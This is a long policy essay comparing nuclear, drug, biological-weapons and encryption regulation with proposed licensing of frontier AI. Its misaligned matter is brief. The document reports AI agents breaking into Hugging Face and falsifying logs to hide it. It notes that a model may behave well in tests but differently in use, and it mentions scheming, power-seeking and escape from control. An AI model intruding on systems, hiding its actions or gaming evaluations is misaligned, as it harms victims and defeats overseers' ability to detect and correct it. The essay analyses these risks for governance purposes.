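In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the conflicting jobs of encouraging commercial nuclear power and deciding which reactors were safe enough to build. By the early 1970s critics accused it of neglecting safety for growth. In 1971 a federal court found that it had not taken its environmental duties seriously. At hearings on emergency cooling systems soon afterwards, some of the government's own experts doubted that the rules were adequate, and critics charged that managers had discouraged such doubts.

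Congress abolished the agency in 1974. Licensing went to the new NRC, and research and development went to a separate body that later became part of the Department of Energy. The oil crisis was another motive, since Congress wanted a stronger agency for energy research.

The old agency had a reason to favour the industry even without bribes or lobbying, because part of its job was to make the industry grow. In the usual form of regulatory capture, companies win over a regulator that began as independent, and separating promotion from regulation does nothing to prevent that. Industry fees, for example, pay for much of the FDA's drug work. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the base revenue from drug companies at about $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027. A company pays whether or not its drug succeeds, so it cannot buy an approval this way. But the industry negotiates the fee programme,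 including the review targets, with the agency every five years.

The recent nuclear reforms bring promotion and licensing somewhat closer together again. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, required the agency to propose new rules within nine months and finish them within 18, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that will let applicants reuse data from demonstration reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments oversee. Those departments want the reactors to succeed. One Army programme, for example, has awarded up to $2.2 billion for small reactors at military bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on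 DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

Opponents of the data rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubted that the NRC would stay independent. The agency replied that it would still review every application itself and that the safety requirements had not changed. It may have trouble reviewing applications with fewer experienced people. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said the agency had lost its most senior staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) adds that in November the NRC narrowed the role of its expert committee on reactor safety. The law still separates the NRC from the promoters of nuclear power, but that separation matters less if the agency must rely on their data and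 cannot check it. Anyone drafting one of the proposed charters for an AI regulator would need to consider the regulator's staff and the evidence it relies on, as well as its place in the government.

### A six-month delay against a wrongful approval

Purely illustrative figures for Larkfield, the invented company that wants to release its hacking-capable model in June, can show how the two errors compare. Suppose the model would bring the public $20 billion of benefits a year, so a six-month review would cost $10 billion. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and that the review would catch half of the models that would otherwise cause one.

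Let *p* be the probability that the model would cause a catastrophe if Larkfield released it without a review. The expected damage is then *p* × $1 trillion, and the review prevents half of it.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected damage without review | Damage the review prevents | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
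| 2% | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion |

The review breaks even when *p* is 2%. At 0.1%, the delay causes 20 times as much harm as the review prevents, and at 10%, the review prevents five times as much harm as the delay causes. People who disagree about AI policy often have estimates of *p* that differ by more than this range, so they can accept every other number here and still reach opposite conclusions.

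The break-even probability depends as much on the share of dangerous models the review catches as on the cost of a catastrophe. If the review caught only one dangerous model in ten, the break-even probability would rise from 2% to 10%. If it again caught half but a catastrophe cost $10 trillion, the break-even probability would fall to 0.2%. An FDA reviewer can estimate such quantities from trials on thousands of patients, but an AI regulator would have to guess most of them.

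### Would the same model suit frontier AI?

Carpenter, who has spent much of his career studying the FDA, and Ezell examine that difficulty in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to stop the company from proceeding, based on the results. This works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and its makers, observe the tests and measure the main risks. They find that frontier AI meets these conditions poorly, though they do not claim that it never could.

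An agency that approves AI models would have trouble defining what it has approved. A drug is a particular molecule, and every patient's experience of it adds to what the regulator knows. But other companies can retrain an AI model after its release or connect it to software that gives it new abilities, so the problem of updates that Guha and colleagues raised extends to changes the developer never made.

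The harms are also hard to quantify. Toxicologists know that many drugs damage the liver, and they can estimate how often. An AI regulator may be able to identify a danger but not estimate its probability, and there may be other dangers no one has thought of. Experts can attack a model to look for weaknesses (red-teaming), but they mostly try attacks they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well in a test but differently in use.

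An AI model can also be dangerous before release. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell, like Gregory Smith, therefore consider licensing data centres and training runs too. Developers abroad could escape the rules altogether.

Carpenter and Ezell still see some uses for the FDA model. A demanding regulator gives companies a reason to test more, and a company that expects to need many future approvals has a strong reason to behave well. Frontier training takes so much computing power that outsiders may be able to detect it, and if only a few companies can afford it, a regulator can keep track of them. But even the FDA struggles to enforce its conditions once a product is on sale. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008.

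The FDA's history suggests starting with lighter rules. In 1906 Congress let the government act against bad medicines only after they were on the market. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, it required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 it required them to prove that the drug worked. The science of drug testing developed alongside the law. Carpenter and Ezell think AI reporting rules could help a regulator learn in a similar way, but they concede that the worst AI risks might leave no chance to learn from the first disaster.

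Supporters of licensing put more weight on that concession. In *Safe before sale*, a 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop argued for FDA-style approval at several stages of an AI model's life, with the burden of proof on the developer. Supporters can answer the complaint about unmeasurable harm by citing the drug statute, under which too little information is a reason to refuse approval. They can also argue that nobody will pay for better safety tests until release depends on passing them, much as drug companies ran larger trials because the FDA demanded them.

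Nuclear regulation also supports the case for licensing AI, because it shows that a regulator can license something whose worst accident is very rare. The NRC has had few meltdowns to study, so its engineers estimate the chance of one by working out which pumps, valves and power supplies would have to fail together, and how often each fails. This works because engineers understand how a reactor's parts behave, but nobody yet understands the inside of a frontier model nearly as well. Until someone does, a strict burden of proof could amount to a ban, because a developer might have no way to meet it however safe its model was. A lenient one would let the agency approve models on tests that might not detect the danger. Supporters of a strict rule can reply that a ban is right when the possible loss is large enough, but that is an argument for a moratorium, which the FDA comparison does little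 to support.

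## Biological weapons: voluntary declarations between states

No agency can license what a state does in its own laboratories, so governments that wanted to abolish biological weapons had to rely on promises and what they could learn about one another. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective use. It has no inspectors because the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory, and the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, thought the weapons had too little military value to justify holding out for inspections. Inspectors would also have struggled to tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant, since both grow bacteria in the same kinds of tank.

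A member that suspects another of cheating can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. No member made such a complaint until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

### What a state declares

In 1986, after years of American accusations that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, the members agreed on confidence-building measures, which would let states see more of each other's conduct. The stated aim was to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and declarations were about as much as everyone would accept. Each state would report every year on its highest-security laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. It would also encourage its scientists to publish their work and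 meet foreign colleagues.

In 1991 the members widened the declarations to cover biodefence, or research on protection against biological attack. A state with a biodefence programme now describes the programme's aims and funding, and gives the staff numbers and floor area of its main laboratories. Every state is also supposed to list its vaccine plants and relevant laws, and to disclose any offensive or defensive programme it has run since 1946.

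A small UN office in Geneva receives the forms and makes them available to the other members, but does not check them. The public sees only some of them, because *CBM statistics* (2024), the list of submissions kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), links only to declarations that states have agreed to publish. The duty to file is political, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty. Roughly half of the nearly 190 members now file each year, but for most of the scheme's history fewer than half did. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues call the declarations a promising tool, but note that few people analyse them and that there are doubts about their completeness and accuracy.

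### What the declarations missed

Soon after signing the Convention, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. None of the declarations the Soviet Union filed from 1987 onwards disclosed the programme.

The one large clue had been an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not prove it. Proof that a programme existed came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts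 denied everything, but at one site a staff member told David Kelly, a British microbiologist, about work on smallpox, which the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only in Moscow. A second senior scientist, now known as Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme in more detail.

That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and Russia used the new form on past activities to declare offensive work up to March 1992. The British and American governments thought the declaration incomplete. In September 1992 the three countries agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites, and that visits to military sites would follow once they had settled the rules.

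British and American teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited Pfizer plants in the United States and a vaccine maker in Britain. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites. Britain and the United States most wanted to see the Russian army's laboratories, while Russia insisted on equal access. Russia also treated a former wartime plant in Indiana as evidence that the Americans had kept some biological weapons capacity. Drug companies disliked showing their factories to foreign officials. The visits stopped, and the talks had lapsed by about 1996. Reciprocity had made the agreement acceptable to Russia, but it also gave Russia an easy way to stall, because it could cite any Western refusal to justify its own.

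The United States also left out of its declarations several secret biodefence projects that the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001. In one, the Pentagon built a small germ factory from commercial parts to find out whether terrorists could do the same. American officials considered the projects lawful, but a foreign intelligence service that discovered such a factory would have had good reason to wonder whether it was meant for making weapons.

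### The failed protocol of 2001

From 1995 to 2001 the members negotiated a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory. A new international organisation would have made short visits to declared sites, some chosen at random, and could have investigated a site if one member accused another.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He argued that it would not help anyone catch cheats, because a violator could keep its weapons work away from declared sites or clean up before a visit. He also said that honest countries would risk exposing their biodefence work and their companies' trade secrets. The Bush administration also feared that the protocol would weaken controls on exports of biological equipment.

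European governments and other supporters accepted that the protocol could not prove a state was complying, but argued that it would make cheating harder. A violator would have to maintain a cover story in front of visitors who might return. Supporters also expected compulsory declarations to give intelligence agencies more to compare with their own information. Some specialists who wanted inspections thought years of compromise had made the draft too weak, so it had few enthusiastic defenders.

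The negotiations never resumed, though nobody formally ended their mandate. In 2022 the members created a new working group, which the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) describes as without prejudice to the old mandate. UNIDIR (2026) lists verification and "possible legally binding measures" among the subjects the group is meant to consider. The old disagreement continues there in a new form. According to CBW Events, which reports on the meetings, some states see voluntary transparency as a distraction from formal verification, while others see it as a way to test ideas that verification might later use.

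### When a declaration is worth believing

Suppose a government's rivals think there is a 20% chance it has a secret weapons programme, and it then files a declaration that it has none. An honest government would certainly file this declaration, while a cheating one would do so with probability *s*. By Bayes' rule, the rivals should now put the chance of a secret programme at 0.2*s* / (0.2*s* + 0.8).

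A declaration reassures rivals only to the extent that dishonest governments are less likely than honest ones to file it. If every cheat would file a false declaration, *s* is 1 and the chance that a declaring government is cheating stays at 20%. If half of the cheats would rather stay silent than lie, the chance falls to about 11%, and if nine in ten would, it falls to about 2%.

States need a reason not to lie in their declarations. If a state would gain *G* from a false declaration and lose *C* if exposed, it benefits from lying whenever *G* is greater than *q* × *C*, where *q* is the probability of exposure. Before 1989 the Soviet government had reason to think *q* was low, and its veto in the Security Council limited *C*. Failing to file a declaration should arouse suspicion if honest governments always file, but when about half of the members file nothing, a cheat can do the same without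 standing out.

Inspections help by raising *q*, but they also burden honest governments. The dispute in 2001 was largely about the size of these two effects. A visit that rarely exposes a cheat and often exposes a trade secret mostly harms those who comply. The American case against the draft was stronger for random visits to declared sites than for investigations of suspected ones, where a violator would have had more to fear. But the United States offered no alternative verification scheme, so the probability of exposure continued to depend on spies and defectors.

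### The value of talking without proof

Much suspicion between states is mistaken, and a declaration can reduce it even if it exposes no violation. A new high-security laboratory looks less suspicious if its owner announced it years earlier and published its research. CBW Events also notes that preparing a declaration can help a government carry out the treaty at home, since officials have to collect information on the country's laboratories.

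Declarations also create a record that foreign governments can check. When a defector names an institute, they can see whether the state ever declared it and, if not, ask why. A state that lies must then keep its answers consistent over many years and across many officials, which is harder than telling a single lie. Through regular meetings, officials also learn whom to call in a crisis.

Contact can also help spread a lie. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present the contaminated-meat account of Sverdlovsk and persuaded some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, that it was plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city, interviewed the victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. This independent evidence corrected the false impression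 the Soviet doctors had given him in 1988.

### The American and Chinese AI channel

The United States and China have now begun something similar for AI, though it is at a much earlier stage. Fudan University traces their earlier attempt to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to talks in Geneva in May 2024. The two countries discussed AI again during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

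President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their accounts nearly match but use different names for the talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use President Trump's preferred term. Neither government defined an incident, said what information it would share, or gave a date for opening the channel.

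The leaders differed more in tone. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he told reporters that America was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A leader who thinks his country is ahead has an obvious reason to share little, though a warning about an escaped AI agent need not reveal how its developer trained it.

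On 10 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

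After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced what he described as a major achievement, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he limited the promise to "major" military action, which would exclude a great deal, such as a drone choosing a single target. Either version would be hard to check. A weapon can look the same from outside whether or not its software waits for a person, and a person who approves every recommendation within seconds adds little to the decision. On the reasoning above, the promise should barely change either side's estimate of what the other will do.

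The incident channel could work better, because some incidents leave evidence that the victim can find. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would probably prompt a notification. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital might well notice, and American silence would then look bad. But detection is far from certain. Agents built with OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

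Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. A state has little reason to report its own attack. A laboratory accident may leave no trace abroad, so the other government would learn of it only if told, and the government of the country where it happened might not know either. Triolo pointed out that both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. Without such rules, the governments could share only what companies chose to tell them.

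Even so, the channel may be useful before anyone can verify the information exchanged through it. If an AI system caused damage across a border, the victim's government would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack, and a prompt explanation from a familiar official could prevent retaliation. The two militaries already hold similar talks about encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met in May and again in November to review how both sides had followed an agreed set of rules. Those officers can use the rules to decide what to compare in their crews' accounts of the same encounter. The AI dialogue still needs an agreed definition of an incident before its officials can do the same.

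## Encryption software: when courts limited an export licence

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide from the intelligence agencies. The State Department therefore listed it as a munition, alongside tanks and body armour, and nobody could export it without a licence. Several people who wanted to distribute encryption code argued in court that the licence requirement was a form of censorship. A company challenging AI licensing would probably make the same argument, so the rulings matter, though they settled less than people often claim.

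### A licence to publish four pages of code

In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, submitted an encryption method called Snuffle to the State Department, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. He had described it in an academic paper and in source code, the text that programmers write and read. The code filled fewer than four printed pages. Bernstein was also making a political point about the export rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that nobody can easily reverse. He thought this distinction was absurd because Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of a hash function.

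The department replied that he needed a licence to export the code, the paper and a set of instructions in plain English. It dropped its claim over the paper only in June 1995, after he sued. "Export" included posting code on the Internet, unless the author took steps to keep foreigners out, and showing it to a foreigner inside the United States.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. An applicant had to submit the software, and officials decided whether its export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The rules did not say what would make an export inconsistent with those interests. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department but could not ask a court to review the decision. Exporting without a licence was a crime. Prosecutors had investigated Philip Zimmermann after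 his popular encryption program appeared on the Internet, but they dropped the case without charging him.

### Opposite rulings in Washington and California

In 1994, the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints the source code for several encryption methods. The department said he could, but when he asked about a diskette containing the same code, it said he needed a licence. Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld that decision in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belonged on the munitions list, so Karn could not challenge the distinction as arbitrary under administrative law. He could still bring constitutional claims, but Richey held that the rule was content-neutral, meaning it did not depend on the ideas in the code,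 and that it passed the fairly lenient test for such rules.

In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in Bernstein's case that source code is speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she struck down the State Department's licence requirement as a prior restraint. Bernstein then challenged the Commerce Department's new rules, and in August 1997 Patel struck those down too, partly because they treated encryption more strictly than other software. A stay kept her order from taking effect while the government appealed.

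On 6 May 1999, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because code can control a machine. Fletcher replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands too, and that this should not allow the government to license speech.

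Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He argued that most people who export encryption code want to encrypt something, and few want to discuss the code. He thought Bernstein might be able to challenge the use of the rules against his own academic work, but not the whole licensing scheme. The law has never fully settled whether software is expression or a working tool. *Code as Speech*, a comparison of the encryption cases, notes that a programmer can copyright source code like a book and patent it like a machine.

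### The three Freedman safeguards

American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after publication. An official who can refuse a licence can silence people without giving a good reason, and people who need the official's approval may censor themselves. Fletcher cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they avoided criticising the export rules because they were at the regulators' mercy. Frontier AI developers could easily end up in the same position if they needed licences.

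The government can sometimes block a publication on national security grounds, but it must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In Bernstein's case, the government did not claim that his code met that test.

A licensing scheme can also survive if its procedure protects the applicant well enough. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have approved it, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the scheme lacked three safeguards:

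- The censor must decide within a short, fixed period.
- The applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
- The censor must go to court to suppress the film, and must prove there that suppression is justified.

The encryption licence failed on timing. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline, so a referral could delay a decision indefinitely. The department also had to decide internal appeals only "within a reasonable time".

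The export rules also failed because they did not allow judicial review. Fletcher added that review would have meant little even if it had been available, because a judge cannot easily say that officials misapplied a standard as vague as the national interest.

The encryption rules did not require the government to start the lawsuit. The panel did not decide whether they had to, because the licence had already failed the other two tests. The Supreme Court had divided over this safeguard in 1990, in a case about licences for sex shops and similar businesses. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for three justices, thought the government need not start the lawsuit when the applicant has enough at stake to do so, but three others thought it must.

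### How the government avoided a final ruling

The victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and their order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), withdrew Fletcher's opinion. By then the government had announced that it would relax the rules. Shari Steele, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that backed Bernstein, complained that officials would still review source code before anyone could export it.

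The rule that the Commerce Department issued on 14 January 2000 exempted publicly available source code from the licence, as long as the author told the government where to find it or sent a copy. For academics like Bernstein, this replaced the licence with something close to a transparency requirement. At the court's request, both sides filed letters about the new rule, and EFF (2000) reported that both asked for the case to go back to Patel. The larger panel never heard the case.

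Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had lost a similar case. He wanted to post encryption code on his course website, and the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for the electronic version. He won his appeal in the Sixth Circuit on 4 April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read. But they did not decide whether the licence requirement was lawful, and sent that question back to the trial judge to consider under the relaxed rules.

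Bernstein still objected to the remaining restrictions. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of them, according to Bernstein's press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (cr.yp.to, 2003). McCullagh (2003) reported for CNET News that Patel dismissed the case after receiving such assurances. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, and the government avoided a precedent. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a post on the law professor Michael Froomkin's blog, accused the government of easing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The government might answer that encryption had spread so widely by then that the old rules no longer served much purpose.

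Lawyers still cite Fletcher's opinion for its reasoning, but it binds no court. Patel's and Richey's decisions never bound other judges, and an appeals court sent Karn's case back in 1997 after the licensing rules changed. *Junger* binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but only in holding that the First Amendment protects source code. The Supreme Court has never ruled on an export licence for software. *Freedman* still binds courts throughout the United States, but a court would apply it to an AI licence only after deciding that the licence restrained speech.

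### Code, weights and hosted access

An AI licence could cover several things, some with a stronger claim to constitutional protection than others. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines them in turn. Alex Mark, a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did the legal analysis, and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supervised it. They want the government to restrict dangerous models, so they are looking for a law that would survive in court.

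The source code for training and running a model has the strongest claim to First Amendment protection. Engineers write it, discuss it and teach it to students, as Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects it, though perhaps less firmly when a company keeps it for commercial use. *Junger* supports their view, since the judges referred to source code in general, not only academic work.

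Model weights are the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training. People cannot read them, so Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the zeros and ones that a computer runs, and conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect them. The Ninth Circuit panel expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve it and neither side had given evidence about how people use it. Mark and Scher are therefore wrong to say that the court refused to protect it. A developer could still argue that researchers publish weights so that others can study them. But most people who download weights want to run the model, and Nelson's objection to protecting encryption code applies more strongly to numbers that even experts cannot read.

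With a hosted service, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and sends customers the results of their requests. Refusing to license the service would block every conversation with the model, including the harmless ones. The government might compare the licence to a building permit. The Supreme Court accepts building permits, even for a newspaper's printing plant, because they give officials few chances to censor. Fletcher rejected that comparison for encryption because the export rules repeatedly put scientists' work before the same officials. A developer that releases several models a year could make the same argument.

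Mark and Scher treat both limits on hosted access and limits on releasing weights as licences that need procedural safeguards. However, a regulator can often choose a narrower restriction for a hosted service. If Larkfield, the invented company, hosted its model, the regulator could let only vetted security firms use the model's hacking abilities, and could change that rule later. Once Larkfield has published the weights, nobody can recall them. A complete ban may therefore be easier to defend for releasing weights than for hosted access.

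### Whose speech is a model's answer?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking when a model answers a question. In his view, the model has no constitutional rights, and the developer did not choose the message because it built a system that can produce almost any output and cannot predict which one it will produce. The user is seeking an answer they don't already have, so they are no more speaking than someone who hears a friend answer their question. A company's rights come from those of its members, so owning the model does not make its outputs protected speech.

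Among the scholars Salib argues against, Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute a model's output to its programmers. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson think it will often be the developer's speech, while Cass Sunstein thinks it is usually the user's. Mark and Scher come closest to Sunstein. They see a model as a tool that amplifies human speech, and think users keep their protection even if the tool is unpredictable.

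Both sides have a point, depending on what the user is doing. A political speech that someone drafts and a model rewords is still that person's speech, but when an agent is asked to find weaknesses in a network and works alone for a day, the thousands of lines it produces look much less like the user's expression. Developers also have a better claim than Salib allows when they train a model to follow published principles, because they can test its answers on thousands of questions and retrain it before release. Salib compares such training to raising a child, and parents do not usually speak through their children, but parents cannot test and retrain a child in this way.

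Salib would still give model outputs some indirect protection, because people have a right to listen and models help them to speak. He thinks the government needs only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason to restrict what people can hear from a speaker without rights. That standard may be too lenient. The Supreme Court used similar words in 1972 when it let the government refuse a visa to a Marxist economist whom American professors had invited to speak, but judges are unusually deferential about immigration. In 1965, the Court had struck down a law that made Americans send in a form before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. It ruled for the readers even though the foreign authors had no First Amendment rights to assert.

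Under either view, a regulator would face constitutional problems if it refused a licence because a model criticised the President. The disagreement matters more for a rule against explaining how to make a biological weapon. If the explanation is protected speech, the rule must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Salib fears that Congress would weaken its safety laws to pass that test.

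### Could an AI licence survive?

Mark and Scher think a licence could survive even if a court decides that models or their outputs are speech. They want Congress to require clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review, and to make the government justify any refusal. Under a 2002 Supreme Court ruling on permits for rallies in Chicago's parks, a court that found the licence content-neutral would not require all the *Freedman* safeguards, but it would still expect adequate standards and effective judicial review.

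A court might well find that an AI licence depends on content. Safety tests mostly consist of questions and answers in text, and training a model to refuse some requests can also change its answers on politics. Mark and Scher reply that testing for scheming or power-seeking targets conduct, and that preventing a biological attack would be a compelling interest anyway. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to terrorist organisations without proving that an attack was imminent. But the Sixth Circuit said in *Junger* that the government must show its feared harms are "real, not merely conjectural". Such harm will be easier to show for a model that has helped testers plan an attack than for one that might someday escape human control. Mark and Scher concede that some courts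 may find loss of control too abstract.

Courts have often upheld limits on software since Bernstein's case, as Mark and Scher point out. In 2001 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order forbidding a website to post it. In a closer parallel, a Texas judge refused in 2015 to suspend the State Department's export controls on files for printing guns, though that ruling was only preliminary.

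Suppose Congress gave an agency 60 days to decide on Larkfield's model, and the model would be approved automatically if the agency missed the deadline. To refuse approval, the agency would have to sue within a week and prove its case to a judge, who would rule quickly. This procedure would satisfy *Freedman*, but it would put the burden of proof on the agency, whereas drug companies must prove their own case. The agency would therefore have to allow the model's release if the evidence was too weak. If it had to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it would lose even when the risk was 30%, although a much smaller risk could justify refusal.

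Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the agency to prove only that the model can break into a well-defended network without help, which it could demonstrate in a test. That would work for abilities that testers know how to measure, but not for dangers nobody has thought to test for. A court might also follow O'Connor and let the agency wait for Larkfield to sue. A large developer could afford to sue, but a university laboratory releasing an open model might give up.

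Research would be harder to restrict than models. Mark and Scher think an order classifying AI research would face the same legal test as the government's attempt to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers. The best precedent they cite for such an order is a 1979 court order against a magazine article on how the hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information.

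Mark and Scher identify other obstacles besides free speech. No federal agency now has the power to license frontier models, and courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency authority over a question of great economic importance. The agency would then need months to write its rules. White House review can take up to 90 days before publication and another 90 afterwards, with 30 to 60 days or more of public comment in between. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive the review and the comment period. That would save time, but a vague standard can harm applicants, as *Bernstein* shows, and outsiders would lose their chance to object to one before the agency used it.

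MIRI's page for *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) calls the work a starting point "rather than the final word" and says the subject lies outside the supervising team's expertise. The analysis also leaves out the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. If a court held that refusing a licence takes the value of a finished model, the government could owe a developer billions of dollars for an otherwise lawful refusal.

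## AI companies' pledges and voluntary testing

Frontier developers have made many voluntary commitments since 2023, mostly at the request of governments. Nobody can sue a developer merely for breaking one of these commitments, though a developer can challenge a licence in court, as Bernstein did. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public promise about safety might count as deception, but the agency would have to prove it.

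### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study the risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change.

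The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. At first the promises covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the original terms, a company with less advanced models could have signed without taking on any obligations.

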